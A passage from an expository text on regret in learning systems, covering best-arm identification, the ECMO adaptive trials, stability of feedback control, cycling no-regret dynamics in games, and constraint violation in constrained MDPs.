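Exploring more also reduces the bias. When some arm is inferior, the regret of a policy with a bonus of f/√n grows as f², while the bias, measured in standard errors, falls as 1/f, so halving the bias roughly quadruples regret.

### Finding the best arm

Simple regret is the difference in expected reward between the best arm and the arm the system recommends at the end. It suits a test whose only purpose is to pick a product. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, give the example of a cosmetics firm that compares several formulas for a cream before selling one.

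Low cumulative regret guarantees fairly low simple regret. If a system recommends each arm with a probability equal to its share of the plays, expected simple regret is R/T. But very low cumulative regret also limits how quickly simple regret can fall. If cumulative regret is at most of order ε(T) on every bandit with sale-or-no-sale rewards, Bubeck and colleagues prove that expected simple regret can be as high as

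(Δ/2) e^(−D ε(T)),

where Δ is the smallest gap above zero and D is a constant that depends on the bandit. The result covers three or more arms with different means below 1, in the least favourable order.

The proof considers runs in which the best arm gives only zero rewards. A system with low cumulative regret stops playing such an arm after on the order of ε(T) plays. The probability of that many zeros in a row is about e^(−D ε(T)). If the worst arm has also given only zeros, no recommendation rule can distinguish the two arms.

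When cumulative regret grows as ln T, the lower bound on simple regret becomes a power of T, so doubling the length of the test can divide simple regret by at most a constant. Equal allocation does much better in the long run. If two messages lead 60 and 50 per cent of visitors to buy, splitting about 530 visitors equally between them leaves a 1 per cent chance of recommending the wrong one. With 1,060 visitors, the chance is 0.05 per cent, and with 2,120 it is less than two in a million.

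For shorter tests, Bubeck and colleagues find that policies designed for low cumulative regret can recommend better arms than equal allocation, which gives clearly poor arms as many trials as arms close to the best. The Successive Rejects policy, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe, avoids this by dropping arms during the test. With K arms, it runs in K − 1 phases. In each phase it tries the remaining arms equally often, then drops the one with the lowest average reward. Its simple regret falls exponentially with the length of the test, at a rate that is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

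### Measuring how much better one arm is

Recommending an arm takes less evidence than estimating how much better it is than the others. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and two arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1, trying the inferior arm 100 times adds 10 to regret and estimates its mean with a standard error of 0.1. Reducing that error tenfold, to 0.01, takes 10,000 trials and adds 1,000 to regret, a hundred times as much.

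A policy that attains the Lai–Robbins bound tries the inferior arm about 2,300 times in 100,000 rounds, which leaves a standard error of 0.021. In ten billion rounds, it would try that arm about 4,600 times, and the standard error would still be 0.015. Simchi-Levi and Wang studied this conflict between low regret and precise estimates in 2023. They determined the best possible combinations of cumulative regret and error in the estimated difference between treatments, according to Wang, Chen and Lu, who attribute the error mainly to low-regret policies trying inferior arms too rarely.

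The trade-off is less severe when each round provides more information. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) studies systems that choose several items at once, such as a set of advertisements. These systems can achieve better combinations of regret and precision when they see the result for each item, not just the total. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) cites an argument that the trade-off can disappear if users are diverse enough and do not affect one another. A system that gives each user the arm that looks best for them may then try every arm often enough without deliberate exploration.

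The conflict comes from measuring success by reward. Adaptive allocation can also be used to make estimates more precise. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) describes Neyman regret, which compares the variance of an experiment's estimate with the lowest variance that a fixed allocation could have achieved. If Neyman regret is sublinear, the experiment's precision is the best possible in the long run.

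*Adaptive Experimental Design and Counterfactual Inference* (2022), by Fiez, Gamez and colleagues, then at Amazon, describes a case that shows how a low-regret policy can mislead a business. A marketer used Thompson sampling to compare message A, in use for a year, with a new message B. After day 8, the system sent most visitors to A. On day 14, the marketer found no significant difference between the messages, because too few visitors had seen B. The daily figures then showed that B had done better than A on most days.

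This can happen when sales rates change over time. Suppose that each of two days brings 1,000 visitors:

| Day | Visitors shown A | Sales from A | Visitors shown B | Sales from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (slow) | 500 | 25 (5%) | 500 | 30 (6%) |
| 2 (busy) | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 11 (11%) |
| Both | 1,400 | 115 (8.2%) | 600 | 41 (6.8%) |

B is better on both days, but A has the higher overall average because the system showed it to more visitors on the busy day. A policy that chooses based on these averages will send even more visitors to A.

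Fiez and colleagues instead estimate how many sales each message would have made if every visitor had seen it. Like Exp3, their method divides each day's sales by the probability of showing the message that day. This gives 25/0.5 + 90/0.9 = 150 sales for A and 30/0.5 + 11/0.1 = 170 for B, which correctly ranks B above A. The method needs every arm to have a positive probability in each round, so it does not work for a deterministic policy such as UCB1. Its estimates are also imprecise when that probability is very small.

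Their own method divides visitors equally among the remaining messages and drops a message once the evidence shows that another would have sold more. Its regret is still logarithmic if the means do not change, but if they do, it may drop a message that would later have become the best.

### The ECMO trials

Doctors faced the conflict between reward and evidence in the 1980s, when they tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) on newborns with respiratory failure. An ECMO machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Robert Bartlett led the first randomised trial of ECMO in newborns at the University of Michigan and published the results in 1985. By the usual account, the trial used a "play-the-winner" rule, under which each result changes the next patient's chances of getting each treatment.

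The rule works like drawing balls from an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. The doctors draw a ball to choose the next infant's treatment and put it back. If an infant survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, they add an ECMO ball. In the opposite cases, they add a ball for conventional treatment. Suppose the first infant survives on ECMO and the second dies on conventional treatment. The urn then holds three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. If every infant on ECMO survives, the chance that the next ten all receive it is

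3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13 = 3/13, or 23 per cent.

The trial is usually reported to have given ECMO to eleven infants, who all survived, and conventional treatment to one, who died. If ECMO was better, regret was very low, since only one infant received the inferior treatment. But the result was weak evidence that ECMO was better. A single death is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with any survival rate on conventional treatment up to 97.5 per cent. If the treatments had been equally good and exactly one of the twelve infants was going to die, the chance that it would be the infant on conventional treatment was 1 in 12. Even this calculation treats the allocation as fixed, although it depended on which infants survived.

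*Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, a medical review, reports that the trial drew heavy criticism and that Pearl O'Rourke led a larger one in Boston, published in 1989. In the Boston trial, 28 of 29 infants survived on ECMO and 6 of 10 on conventional treatment. If the treatments had been equally good and the group sizes fixed, the chance that at least four of the five deaths would fall in the conventional group would have been about 1 per cent. But the group sizes were not fixed, because the Boston trial also allocated infants adaptively. *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that both trials led to disputes over how the doctors had randomised the infants and obtained consent.

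The ethical case for adaptive allocation is that the patients in a trial also need treatment. Bubeck and colleagues argue that cumulative regret is the right measure for trials on severe diseases, because a bad choice during the trial does serious harm. In the Boston trial, an equal split would have given conventional treatment to about 20 infants instead of 10. At the observed survival rates, eight or nine of the 39 infants would have died instead of five. A doctor who already believes that ECMO saves lives may find it hard to justify those extra deaths to get a more precise estimate.

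But patients outside the trial need reliable evidence. Doctors who doubt a trial may keep using the inferior treatment, and further trials may have to assign more infants to it. A Cochrane review later combined four trials of ECMO in newborns and, according to the medical review, found that 77 per cent survived with ECMO and 44 per cent with conventional treatment. The Michigan trial had therefore favoured the right treatment, but it had only one infant in its comparison group, too few to settle the question for later patients. Low regret during a trial matters more when the disease is rare, because most patients may be in the trial. For a common disease, even a small improvement in later treatment can outweigh what the trial's own patients lose.

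## Does low regret mean that a feedback system is stable?

A feedback system measures its state and uses the measurement to choose its next action, which in turn affects the next state. Suppose that a machine should stay at a target position, and that its state x is its distance from the target. In each step, a controller applies a correction u, and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, pushes the machine. The next state is

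xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ.

Without corrections, any deviation grows by 20 per cent a step. A linear state feedback controller sets u = −kx, where the number k is the gain. The state then follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − k)xₜ + wₜ.

The machine and its controller form a closed loop. Engineers call such a loop stable in at least two senses, both unrelated to the stability of pull counts. A closed loop is asymptotically stable if, without disturbances, a small deviation stays small and eventually disappears. It has a bounded response if bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. For a fixed gain k, both properties hold exactly when the growth factor, c = 1.2 − k, lies between −1 and 1. With k = 0.6, an undisturbed deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.006 in ten steps. If the machine starts at its target, disturbances no larger than 1 never push it more than 2.5 away.

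When the gain changes over time, a loop can have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose the growth factor at step t is t/(t + 1). An initial deviation of 1 then falls to 1/t, so the loop is asymptotically stable. But it takes longer and longer to recover from each new disturbance, and a push of 1 at every step moves the machine about 500 from its target by step 1,000.

### Why even linear regret is informative

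In a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed T, so a linear bound on regret is almost worthless. The costs of a feedback system have no such ceiling. Suppose that each step costs x² + 10u² and that the disturbances are random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The gain with the lowest long-run average cost is 0.488. Measured against that gain, three others have the following expected regret if the machine starts at its target:

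| Gain | Growth factor | Regret after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 | 36 | 332 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 8 | 6,300 | 692,000 |
| 0.144 | 1.056 | 20 | 4.9 million | more than 10⁴⁹ |

Only the stable loop has linear regret. With a growth factor of 1, disturbances never decay, so the average squared deviation grows in proportion to t and the total cost in proportion to T². With a factor above 1, the cost grows exponentially. The differences are small after ten steps, so a short trial could easily miss them.

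A general theorem extends this pattern to linear systems under linear state feedback, with fixed or time-varying gains. If regret grows at most linearly under adversarial disturbances and the cost rises with the size of the state, the closed loop is asymptotically stable. The proof is short for a fixed gain in the example. The benchmark's cost grows at most linearly, because a stable controller keeps the state bounded under bounded disturbances. A growth factor above 1 or below −1 would make the system's own cost grow exponentially. With a factor of exactly 1, a constant push would make the deviation grow as t and the total cost as T³. Regret can therefore grow at most linearly only if the factor is between −1 and 1.

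The theorem requires the regret bound to hold under every permitted disturbance. Without disturbances, a machine with a growth factor of 1 would stay wherever it started, and its regret would be linear even though it never returned to its target.

Conversely, an asymptotically stable loop has at most linear regret if its response is also bounded and the effects of each disturbance on later states have a finite sum. A stable loop with a fixed gain meets these conditions. The loop with growth factor t/(t + 1) is asymptotically stable but does not meet them, and its regret grows as T³ under a constant disturbance.

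A linear bound therefore separates stable loops from unstable ones but does not show that a stable loop performs well. A gain of 0.6 gives a loss about 0.33 higher per step than the best gain for as long as the machine runs. Sometimes a linear bound is all a designer can expect. *Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems using Online Convex Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on dynamic regret with one term proportional to the total size of the disturbances. If the disturbances persist, the bound grows linearly because they keep pushing the system away from its best resting point.

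### When the cost hides the state

If the machine's cost were 10u² alone, the lowest-cost policy would be to do nothing, and it would have zero regret even as the deviation grew by 20 per cent a step. Capping the cost causes a similar problem. If a deviation adds at most 100 to the cost of each step, a machine that drifts away without correction has at most linear regret, and the theorem no longer applies.

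Discounting can hide the state less obviously. A discount factor of 0.5 halves the weight of a cost for each step of delay, so costs ten steps ahead count for less than a thousandth of their size. Suppose that there are no disturbances and that the cost is again x² + 10u². The lowest possible discounted cost from state x then has the form Px², and the best correction minimises

10u² + 0.5P(1.2x + u)².

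Setting the derivative to zero gives u = −0.6Px / (10 + 0.5P). Substituting this back gives

P = 1 + 7.2P / (10 + 0.5P),

so P is about 2.73 and the best correction is about −0.144x. Its growth factor is 1.056, which makes it the exponentially bad controller from the table above. Yet it is optimal for the discounted cost, so its regret on that cost is zero.

| Correction | Growth factor | Discounted cost from a deviation of 1 | Deviation after 100 steps |
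|---|---|---|---|
| −0.144x | 1.056 | 2.73 | 231 |
| None | 1.2 | 3.57 | 83 million |
| −0.488x | 0.712 | 4.53 | practically zero |

By this measure, doing nothing is better than the correction of −0.488x, which stabilises the machine. A gentler stabilising correction of −0.3x has a cost of 3.19, which is lower than that of doing nothing but still higher than that of the optimal controller. Under the optimal controller, the squared deviation grows by about 11 per cent a step while its weight halves, so the weighted costs shrink and have a finite sum. If the discount factor were above 10/17, or about 0.59, the optimal controller in this example would be stable.

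Planning only a short way ahead can cause the same failure. Many controllers plan a few steps, carry out the first part and plan again from the new state. If the machine's plan were based only on the present state, the next state and the corrections, the best first correction would be −0.109x. The deviation would then grow by 9 per cent a step, even though each plan would have zero regret over its own horizon.

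*On the Guarantees of Minimizing Regret in Receding Horizon* (Martin, Furieri and colleagues, 2023) presents a controller of this kind that minimises regret against a benchmark given every disturbance in advance. To guarantee stability, the design penalises the state in which each plan ends and requires that state to lie in a suitable set. In the example, a penalty of 6.86 times the squared final deviation would account for all later costs and restore the stable correction, −0.488x.

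They chose such a demanding benchmark because the best fixed policy may itself perform badly. In one case they cite, disturbances alternate between random noise and an adversary's choices, and no fixed linear feedback law handles both well.

### Nonlinear systems and rare peaks

For nonlinear systems, a stronger regret guarantee replaces linear regret. In *On the relation between dynamic regret and closed-loop stability*, Nonhoff and Müller (2022) study undisturbed systems whose cost function may change in every step. Each cost function is zero at one resting point and rises with distance from it. They measure regret against a benchmark that is at the current resting point in every step, which makes it a form of dynamic regret. They define regret as bounded if it is at most a constant plus a multiple of the total distance that the resting point moves.

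If the cost function never changes, the resting point does not move, and total regret stays below a constant. Regret cannot be negative in any step, because the benchmark's cost is always zero. The regret per step must therefore tend to zero, and the state must approach the resting point. Asymptotic stability also requires that a small initial deviation never becomes large. Nonhoff and Müller ensure this by assuming that the constant bounding total regret shrinks to zero as the starting point, including the algorithm's internal state, approaches the ideal one.

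A stable system can still have unbounded regret if it settles too slowly. Suppose a system starts at 1 and moves from state x to x/√(1 + x²) at each step. Its state in step t is 1/√t, which tends to zero. But if the cost is the squared deviation from zero, the total cost is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, though very slowly. After a million steps, the deviation is 0.001 and the total cost is about 14.4. Nonhoff and Müller show that regret is bounded only if the system converges fast enough for a suitable bound on the deviations to have a finite sum. With further assumptions about the system and the costs, a similar condition is also sufficient.

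Low regret says less about stability when a system has random disturbances. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that its controller has sublinear regret, and that two kinds of stability follow. The average of the squared outputs and corrections stays bounded, and the average squared tracking error converges to the variance of the noise, the lowest value any controller can achieve. But the largest squared output up to step T is only guaranteed to grow more slowly than T, which doesn't rule out unbounded outputs.

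Rare peaks can keep growing even while the average squared deviation tends to zero. Suppose that a system's output deviates from its target only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, by t^0.4 each time. In a million steps it deviates 20 times, and the last deviation is about 194, but the average squared deviation is only about 0.09. Anyone who needs a limit on every deviation has to prove it separately. If the noise is unbounded, no controller can guarantee such a limit.

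### Controllers that learn the system

The controllers above knew how the machine responds. If the numbers in its equation are unknown, the controller has to estimate them while it steers, and a poor estimate can make the loop unstable. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, show how this affects regret in linear systems with quadratic costs. Apart from a term that depends on the final state, regret has the same order as

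Σₜ (gain error at step t × state at step t)².

If a wrong gain leaves the loop stable, the state keeps a steady average size and regret grows linearly. If the gain makes the loop unstable, both the state and regret grow exponentially. Random disturbances keep the state from settling at zero, so regret can be sublinear only if the gain errors shrink toward zero on average. Faradonbeh and colleagues prove that two randomised learning policies achieve regret close to √T.

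Gibson and Acharya (2025), in *Regret Analysis*, compare this approach with adaptive control, the older engineering theory of controllers that adjust themselves. Researchers in adaptive control try to prove that every signal stays bounded and that the tracking error tends to zero, or at least becomes small. Researchers in online learning usually assume that the inputs are bounded. That is reasonable for a program that predicts house prices, since its predictions do not determine which house comes next. But in a feedback system, the next state depends on the learner's last action, so assuming bounded states amounts to assuming stability.

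Gibson and Acharya recall that early designers used rules of thumb to adjust gains during operation, and that an experimental X-15 aircraft with such an "adaptive" controller crashed in 1967. Researchers then spent decades developing robust methods. One way to keep the learning process stable is to take smaller steps when the inputs are large. For a simple prediction problem with bounded inputs and no noise, Gibson and Acharya show that under this rule the error in the estimated parameters never increases and the prediction error tends to zero.

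They also point out that a learner with optimal regret must learn more and more slowly. A common method adds random corrections to test how the system responds, with variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. This keeps the total regret from the tests at order √T. The method suits a machine that never changes. If wear raised the factor of 1.2 in the example to 1.8, the gain of 0.488 would let deviations grow by 31 per cent a step, and a controller that had almost stopped learning might respond too late. A regret bound for the unchanged machine would not cover this case.

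Learning can also make a system unstable even when every controller it tries is stable on its own. Suppose the state has two parts, (x, y). Controller A changes it to (2y, 0) and controller B changes it to (0, 2x). Without disturbances, either controller brings the state to zero within two steps if the system keeps using it. If the system alternates between them, starting with B, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 8), doubling in size at each step.

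Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, avoid this by keeping each controller for a batch of several steps before switching. Each batch is long enough for the effect of its starting state to shrink by at least half. In the example, two steps would be enough. Their algorithm has regret of order √T against the best resting point that a stable controller could maintain. A separate lemma shows that the state stays bounded, and that bound enters the constant in the regret guarantee. The guarantee therefore relies on stability and could not imply it, because their cost functions do not have to rise with the size of the state.

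### Learners that adapt to each other

A learner's environment may include other learners that adapt to its behaviour and to each other's. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If both show heads at random half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

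Suppose that both players learn by a continuous version of multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of an action at a rate proportional to its advantage over the player's current mixture. The first player starts with an 80 per cent chance of heads and the second with 50 per cent. The second player then moves towards tails, to avoid a match. Once the second player favours tails, the first moves towards tails too, which leads the second back to heads. The two chances of heads pass through these values:

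(80%, 50%) → (50%, 20%) → (20%, 50%) → (50%, 80%) → (80%, 50%).

The cycle repeats forever. If p and q are the players' probabilities of choosing heads, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. It starts at 0.04 but equals 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players can never reach the equilibrium.

Their regret is nevertheless very low. The first player's total regret for not always showing tails is ln((1 − p)/0.2), which never exceeds ln 4, or about 1.39. The player's regret for not always showing heads is never positive. After 1,000 units of time, average regret is therefore at most 0.0014, but the player's chance of showing heads still swings between 80 and 20 per cent.

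Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that this behaviour is common. They study follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each player chooses the mixture of actions with the highest past payoff minus a penalty, which usually discourages relying on a few actions. In continuous time, a player's average regret is at most a constant divided by the time elapsed, whatever the other players do. But in a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, play from almost every starting point returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. Play is sure to settle only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and, in that equilibrium, each player always chooses the same action.

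Constant regret implied convergence in Nonhoff and Müller's setting but does not here, because the benchmark is weaker. Their benchmark was the best resting point in each step, so regret could never be negative and a late deviation always added to the total. Here each player is compared with the best fixed action, and does better than it in some parts of the cycle and worse in others, so the gains and losses cancel. If the benchmark were the best reply at every moment, each player's regret in matching pennies would grow linearly.

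The average of the strategies over time does converge. In the cycle above, each player shows heads half of the time on average. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) reports the general result that average play under no-regret algorithms converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In other games, average play converges only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. This guarantee is weak, and Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite a case in which such an equilibrium uses only actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

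A designer who trains a strategy in simulation can save and use the average strategy. But a system that learns while in use acts on its current strategy, so its users experience the cycle. Researchers therefore also study last-iterate convergence, in which the current strategies themselves approach an equilibrium.

A small change to the learning rule can achieve this. Let x and y be the amounts by which the two players' chances of heads differ from one half. If each player takes a step of size η in the direction that currently improves its payoff, then, as long as neither probability reaches 0 or 1,

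x becomes x + ηy, and y becomes y − ηx.

Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + η², so the players spiral outwards. The extragradient method first calculates where this step would lead, then returns to the starting point and takes the step that would have been best at the new position. The new values are x + η(y − ηx) and y − η(x + ηy), which multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, simple steps increase the distance by about 0.5 per cent, while extragradient steps reduce it by about 0.5 per cent. Optimistic gradient methods also converge in zero-sum games, but several variants of multiplicative weights do not.

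These calculations assume that each player can work out how every action would have performed. If players see only their own rewards, as in a bandit, convergence is slower. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that in zero-sum games the error in the current strategies cannot be guaranteed to fall faster than T^(−1/4), whereas the error in the averages can fall as T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the averages and 100 million for the current strategies. The current strategies converge more slowly because actions become harder to compare near the equilibrium. In matching pennies, as one player approaches an even mixture, the other's two actions earn almost the same reward, so it takes more and more rounds to tell which is better. The paper also gives a general method, based on a simple trade-off between exploration and exploitation, for converting an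 algorithm whose guarantees hold at every horizon into one whose current strategy converges.

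## Does low regret keep a system within safety limits while it learns?

Cumulative reward and cumulative regret are single sums, so many small gains can offset a serious harm. If a designer counts a harm as a loss of 100, 10,000 gains of 0.01 cancel it. Suppose a risky action earns 0.01 more per round than a safe one but causes this harm once in 20,000 rounds on average. The harm lowers the risky action's expected reward by only 0.005 per round, so it still has the higher expected reward. Over a million rounds, a system that always chooses the risky action has zero regret and causes about 50 harms, while one that always chooses the safe action has a regret of 5,000 and causes none.

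The system learned correctly. The 50 harms result from the penalty of 100, and the safe action would be better if the penalty were above 200. A designer who finds 50 harms unacceptable can either raise the penalty or take the harm out of the reward and set a separate limit on it.

### A price or a limit

Suppose a warehouse robot can work each shift fast or slow. On a fast shift, it delivers 30 parcels and has 2 near misses with workers on average. On a slow shift, it delivers 20 parcels and has no near misses. The designer allows an average of 1 near miss per shift. The best policy within this limit is to choose the speed for each shift by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average of 25 parcels and 1 near miss.

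No fixed penalty for near misses makes this policy the only best one. If each near miss counts as a loss of 4 parcels, a fast shift is worth 30 − 8 = 22 and a slow one 20, so always going fast is best. With a penalty of 6, a fast shift is worth 18, so always going slow is best. With a penalty of exactly 5, both are worth 20, and every policy has zero regret, including one that always goes fast and has twice the permitted near misses. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that a reward with a fixed penalty need not lead to the best policy within a limit. If the robot had many speeds to choose from, some penalty might lead to a speed that keeps near misses close to the limit, but to find that penalty the designer would need to know how speed affects both deliveries and near misses.

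To set a penalty for near misses, the designer must decide how many parcels a near miss is worth. A limit doesn't require this judgement, but the designer must be able to measure the harm separately and choose an acceptable amount that some policy can achieve. A limit also treats all results below it as equally safe. Suppose the robot could cut its near misses from 1 to 0.1 per shift by delivering one parcel fewer. With only a limit of 1, the best policy would not make this change, but with a penalty of 5 parcels per near miss it would, because the change would avoid 4.5 parcels' worth of near misses.

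### Constrained decision processes and their two scores

A constrained MDP is an MDP with one or more costs, each of which has its own limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, study a system that learns over many episodes, each with the same starting state and number of steps. Before episode t, the system chooses a policy. Let Vₜ be the expected reward of that policy over the episode, Cₜ its expected cost and c the limit. The benchmark is the best policy with an expected cost of at most c, and V⋆ is its expected reward. Over T episodes, the two scores are

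reward regret = Σₜ (V⋆ − Vₜ)

constraint violation = Σₜ (Cₜ − c).

The second score is necessary because a system can earn more than the benchmark by breaking the limit, which makes its reward regret negative.

Both scores are signed sums, so a good episode can cancel a bad one. If the limit is 1 and the cost alternates between 2 and 0 for 1,000 episodes, the violation is zero. Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation. To prevent it, they also define stricter scores that replace every negative term with zero. Counting only the excesses, the violation in this example is 500. The robot's scores over 1,000 shifts show how much the choice matters:

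| Behaviour | Reward regret, signed | Reward regret, shortfalls only | Violation, signed | Violation, excesses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin before each shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate fast and slow shifts | 0 | 2,500 | 0 | 500 |
| Always go fast | −5,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always go slow | 5,000 | 5,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

The first two robots both go fast on about 500 shifts and have about 1,000 near misses, yet only the second has a violation, because the scores use expected costs. Choosing the speed by coin toss gives every shift an expected cost of 1, whichever way the coin lands. The stricter score therefore detects policies that break the limit, but not individual shifts that turn out badly. A designer who wants to prevent bad shifts has to build that into the cost, for example by counting 1 for any shift with more than one near miss and setting the limit at 0.01.

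### Why an adjustable price tends to oscillate

Primal-dual learning combines a limit with a price that the system adjusts as it learns. The price on the cost rises after a violation and falls when there is slack, but never below zero:

new price = max(0, old price + η(Cₜ − c)),

where η is a step size. In practice, the system uses an estimate of Cₜ. It then changes its policy in the direction that does better at the new price. A simpler version, called a dual method, switches at once to the best policy at that price.

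Suppose the robot uses the dual method with a step size of 1, and the price starts at 0. The robot goes fast for five shifts, and each shift raises the price by 1. At a price of 5, the two speeds are equally good. If the robot then goes slow, the price falls to 4, so it goes fast again and the price returns to 5. It alternates from then on. After 1,000 shifts it has gone fast 502 times and slow 498 times, so its violation is 4 with cancellation and 502 without. A step size of 0.1 would not help, because the robot would go fast for 50 shifts and then alternate in the same way.

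The price rule also explains why guarantees for these methods usually allow cancellation. After each update, the new price is at least the old price plus η(Cₜ − c), so the total signed violation is at most the final price divided by η. If the price stays bounded and η is about 1/√T, this total is at most of order √T. But even with a bounded price, the policy can still alternate between exceeding the limit and staying below it.

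Changing the policy gradually does not remove the problem. The policy and the penalty keep adjusting to each other, like the players in matching pennies. When the penalty becomes high enough to favor slowing down, the robot is still going fast so often that the penalty keeps rising. The current policy may therefore not approach the best one, even though the average policy does.

Efroni and colleagues proved bounds of order √T for two methods of this kind, but only on the signed scores. They proved bounds of the same order on both scores without cancellation for two other methods, which use linear programming to solve the whole constrained problem again before each episode. These methods still break the limit at times because their estimates of both cost and reward are optimistic. Their main drawback is the amount of computation they need. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode,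 one version has to solve a linear program with about 25 million variables. Efroni and colleagues left open whether the price-based methods, which need less computation, could also achieve sublinear scores without cancellation.

### Sublinear violation without cancellation

Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave a first positive answer in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Their method adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess cost, which damps the oscillation. Both scores then grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. However, the designer must supply a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit, and must know its slack, the gap between that cost and the limit. The system first repeats this policy for a number of episodes that can grow as 1/slack².

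Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, removed the need to supply a safe policy. One must still exist, and the step size depends on its slack. Their method adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy, weighted by a parameter τ, and shrinks the price slightly at each update:

new price = (1 − ητ) × old price + η(Cₜ − c),

with the result kept between zero and a maximum. The bonus makes the robot's chance of going fast change smoothly as the price passes 5, so with small enough steps the price can settle. It settles where the shrinkage balances the excess cost, that is, where C − c equals τ times the price. With τ = 0.01 and a price of about 5, the robot would have 0.05 near misses per shift above the limit. To remove this excess, τ has to be smaller for longer horizons, which slows learning.

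The resulting bound is of order T^0.93 for both scores. The bound on the average violation per episode therefore falls as T^(−0.07), so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps, the method did much better than the bound. It settled near the limit, while the ordinary primal-dual method kept breaking it. But Müller and colleagues chose the settings by experiment and report that the settings from the theorem would take many episodes to show a benefit. The ordinary method did better on the signed scores.

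Even when safe episodes cannot offset unsafe ones, a sublinear bound on total violation allows many unsafe episodes. If the total excess over T episodes is at most T^a, up to T^a/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. Ignoring constants, a bound of √T with ε = 0.1 allows 10,000 such episodes in a million, or 1 per cent. In 100 million episodes it allows 100,000, or 0.1 per cent. A bound of T^0.93 would allow 3.8 million in a million episodes, so it would not rule out a violation of that size in every episode.

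Later methods have better rates. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) reports that two methods from 2025 achieve √T on both scores without cancellation and without a known safe policy. However, their convergence guarantees apply to the average policy, not the current one.

Their method, FlexDOME, keeps the total excess almost constant, up to logarithmic factors, and also guarantees that the current policy converges. It aims to keep cost below the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as t^(−1/6). The errors from learning shrink at least about as fast, so a large enough margin covers them in every episode after an initial period. The margin reduces reward, and over T episodes the lost reward adds up to a regret of order T^(5/6). For a million episodes, T^(5/6) is 100,000, while √T is 1,000.

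An "almost constant" bound can still be large, because the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of the initial period. With five steps per episode, the formula for that period's length gives about 20 million episodes, even if all its other constants equal one. In experiments with 20 states, FlexDOME's violations stayed near zero over much shorter runs. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to make learning faster, so the experiments do not test the version that the theorem covers.

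Tran and colleagues extend guarantees for the current policy to problems with too many states to list, by describing states and actions with a smaller set of features. For small problems, they also reduce the number of episodes needed to bring the final policy's errors down to ε from order ε^(−14) to order ε^(−6). For ε = 0.1, that means about 10⁶ episodes instead of 10¹⁴, ignoring constants. These guarantees are useful to someone who will train a system and then use only its last policy, but they do not limit violations during training.

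All these results assume that the system restarts after each episode. For systems that run without restarts, *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) improves the bounds on regret and violation from order T^(3/4) to order T^(2/3), under a linear model of rewards, costs and transitions.

### What it takes to guarantee zero violation

A system cannot explore a completely unknown environment without risking a breach of the safety limit because, as Müller and colleagues point out, it cannot identify an unsafe action until it has tried it. A guarantee of zero violations therefore requires prior knowledge.

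*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the designer knows a strictly safe policy and its expected cost. The system repeats this policy until it has enough data to confirm that the policy is safe. Before each later episode, it excludes every policy whose pessimistic cost estimate exceeds the limit, then chooses the remaining policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

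The robot could explore in a similar way. Suppose its designer knows that slow shifts cause no near misses and that no shift can have more than 10. A policy that goes fast with probability 0.1 then has at most 1 expected near miss per shift, even if nobody has ever seen a fast shift. If the robot learns from those shifts that a fast shift has at most 4 near misses on average, it can raise the probability to 0.25. As this bound approaches the true average of 2, the probability approaches 0.5.

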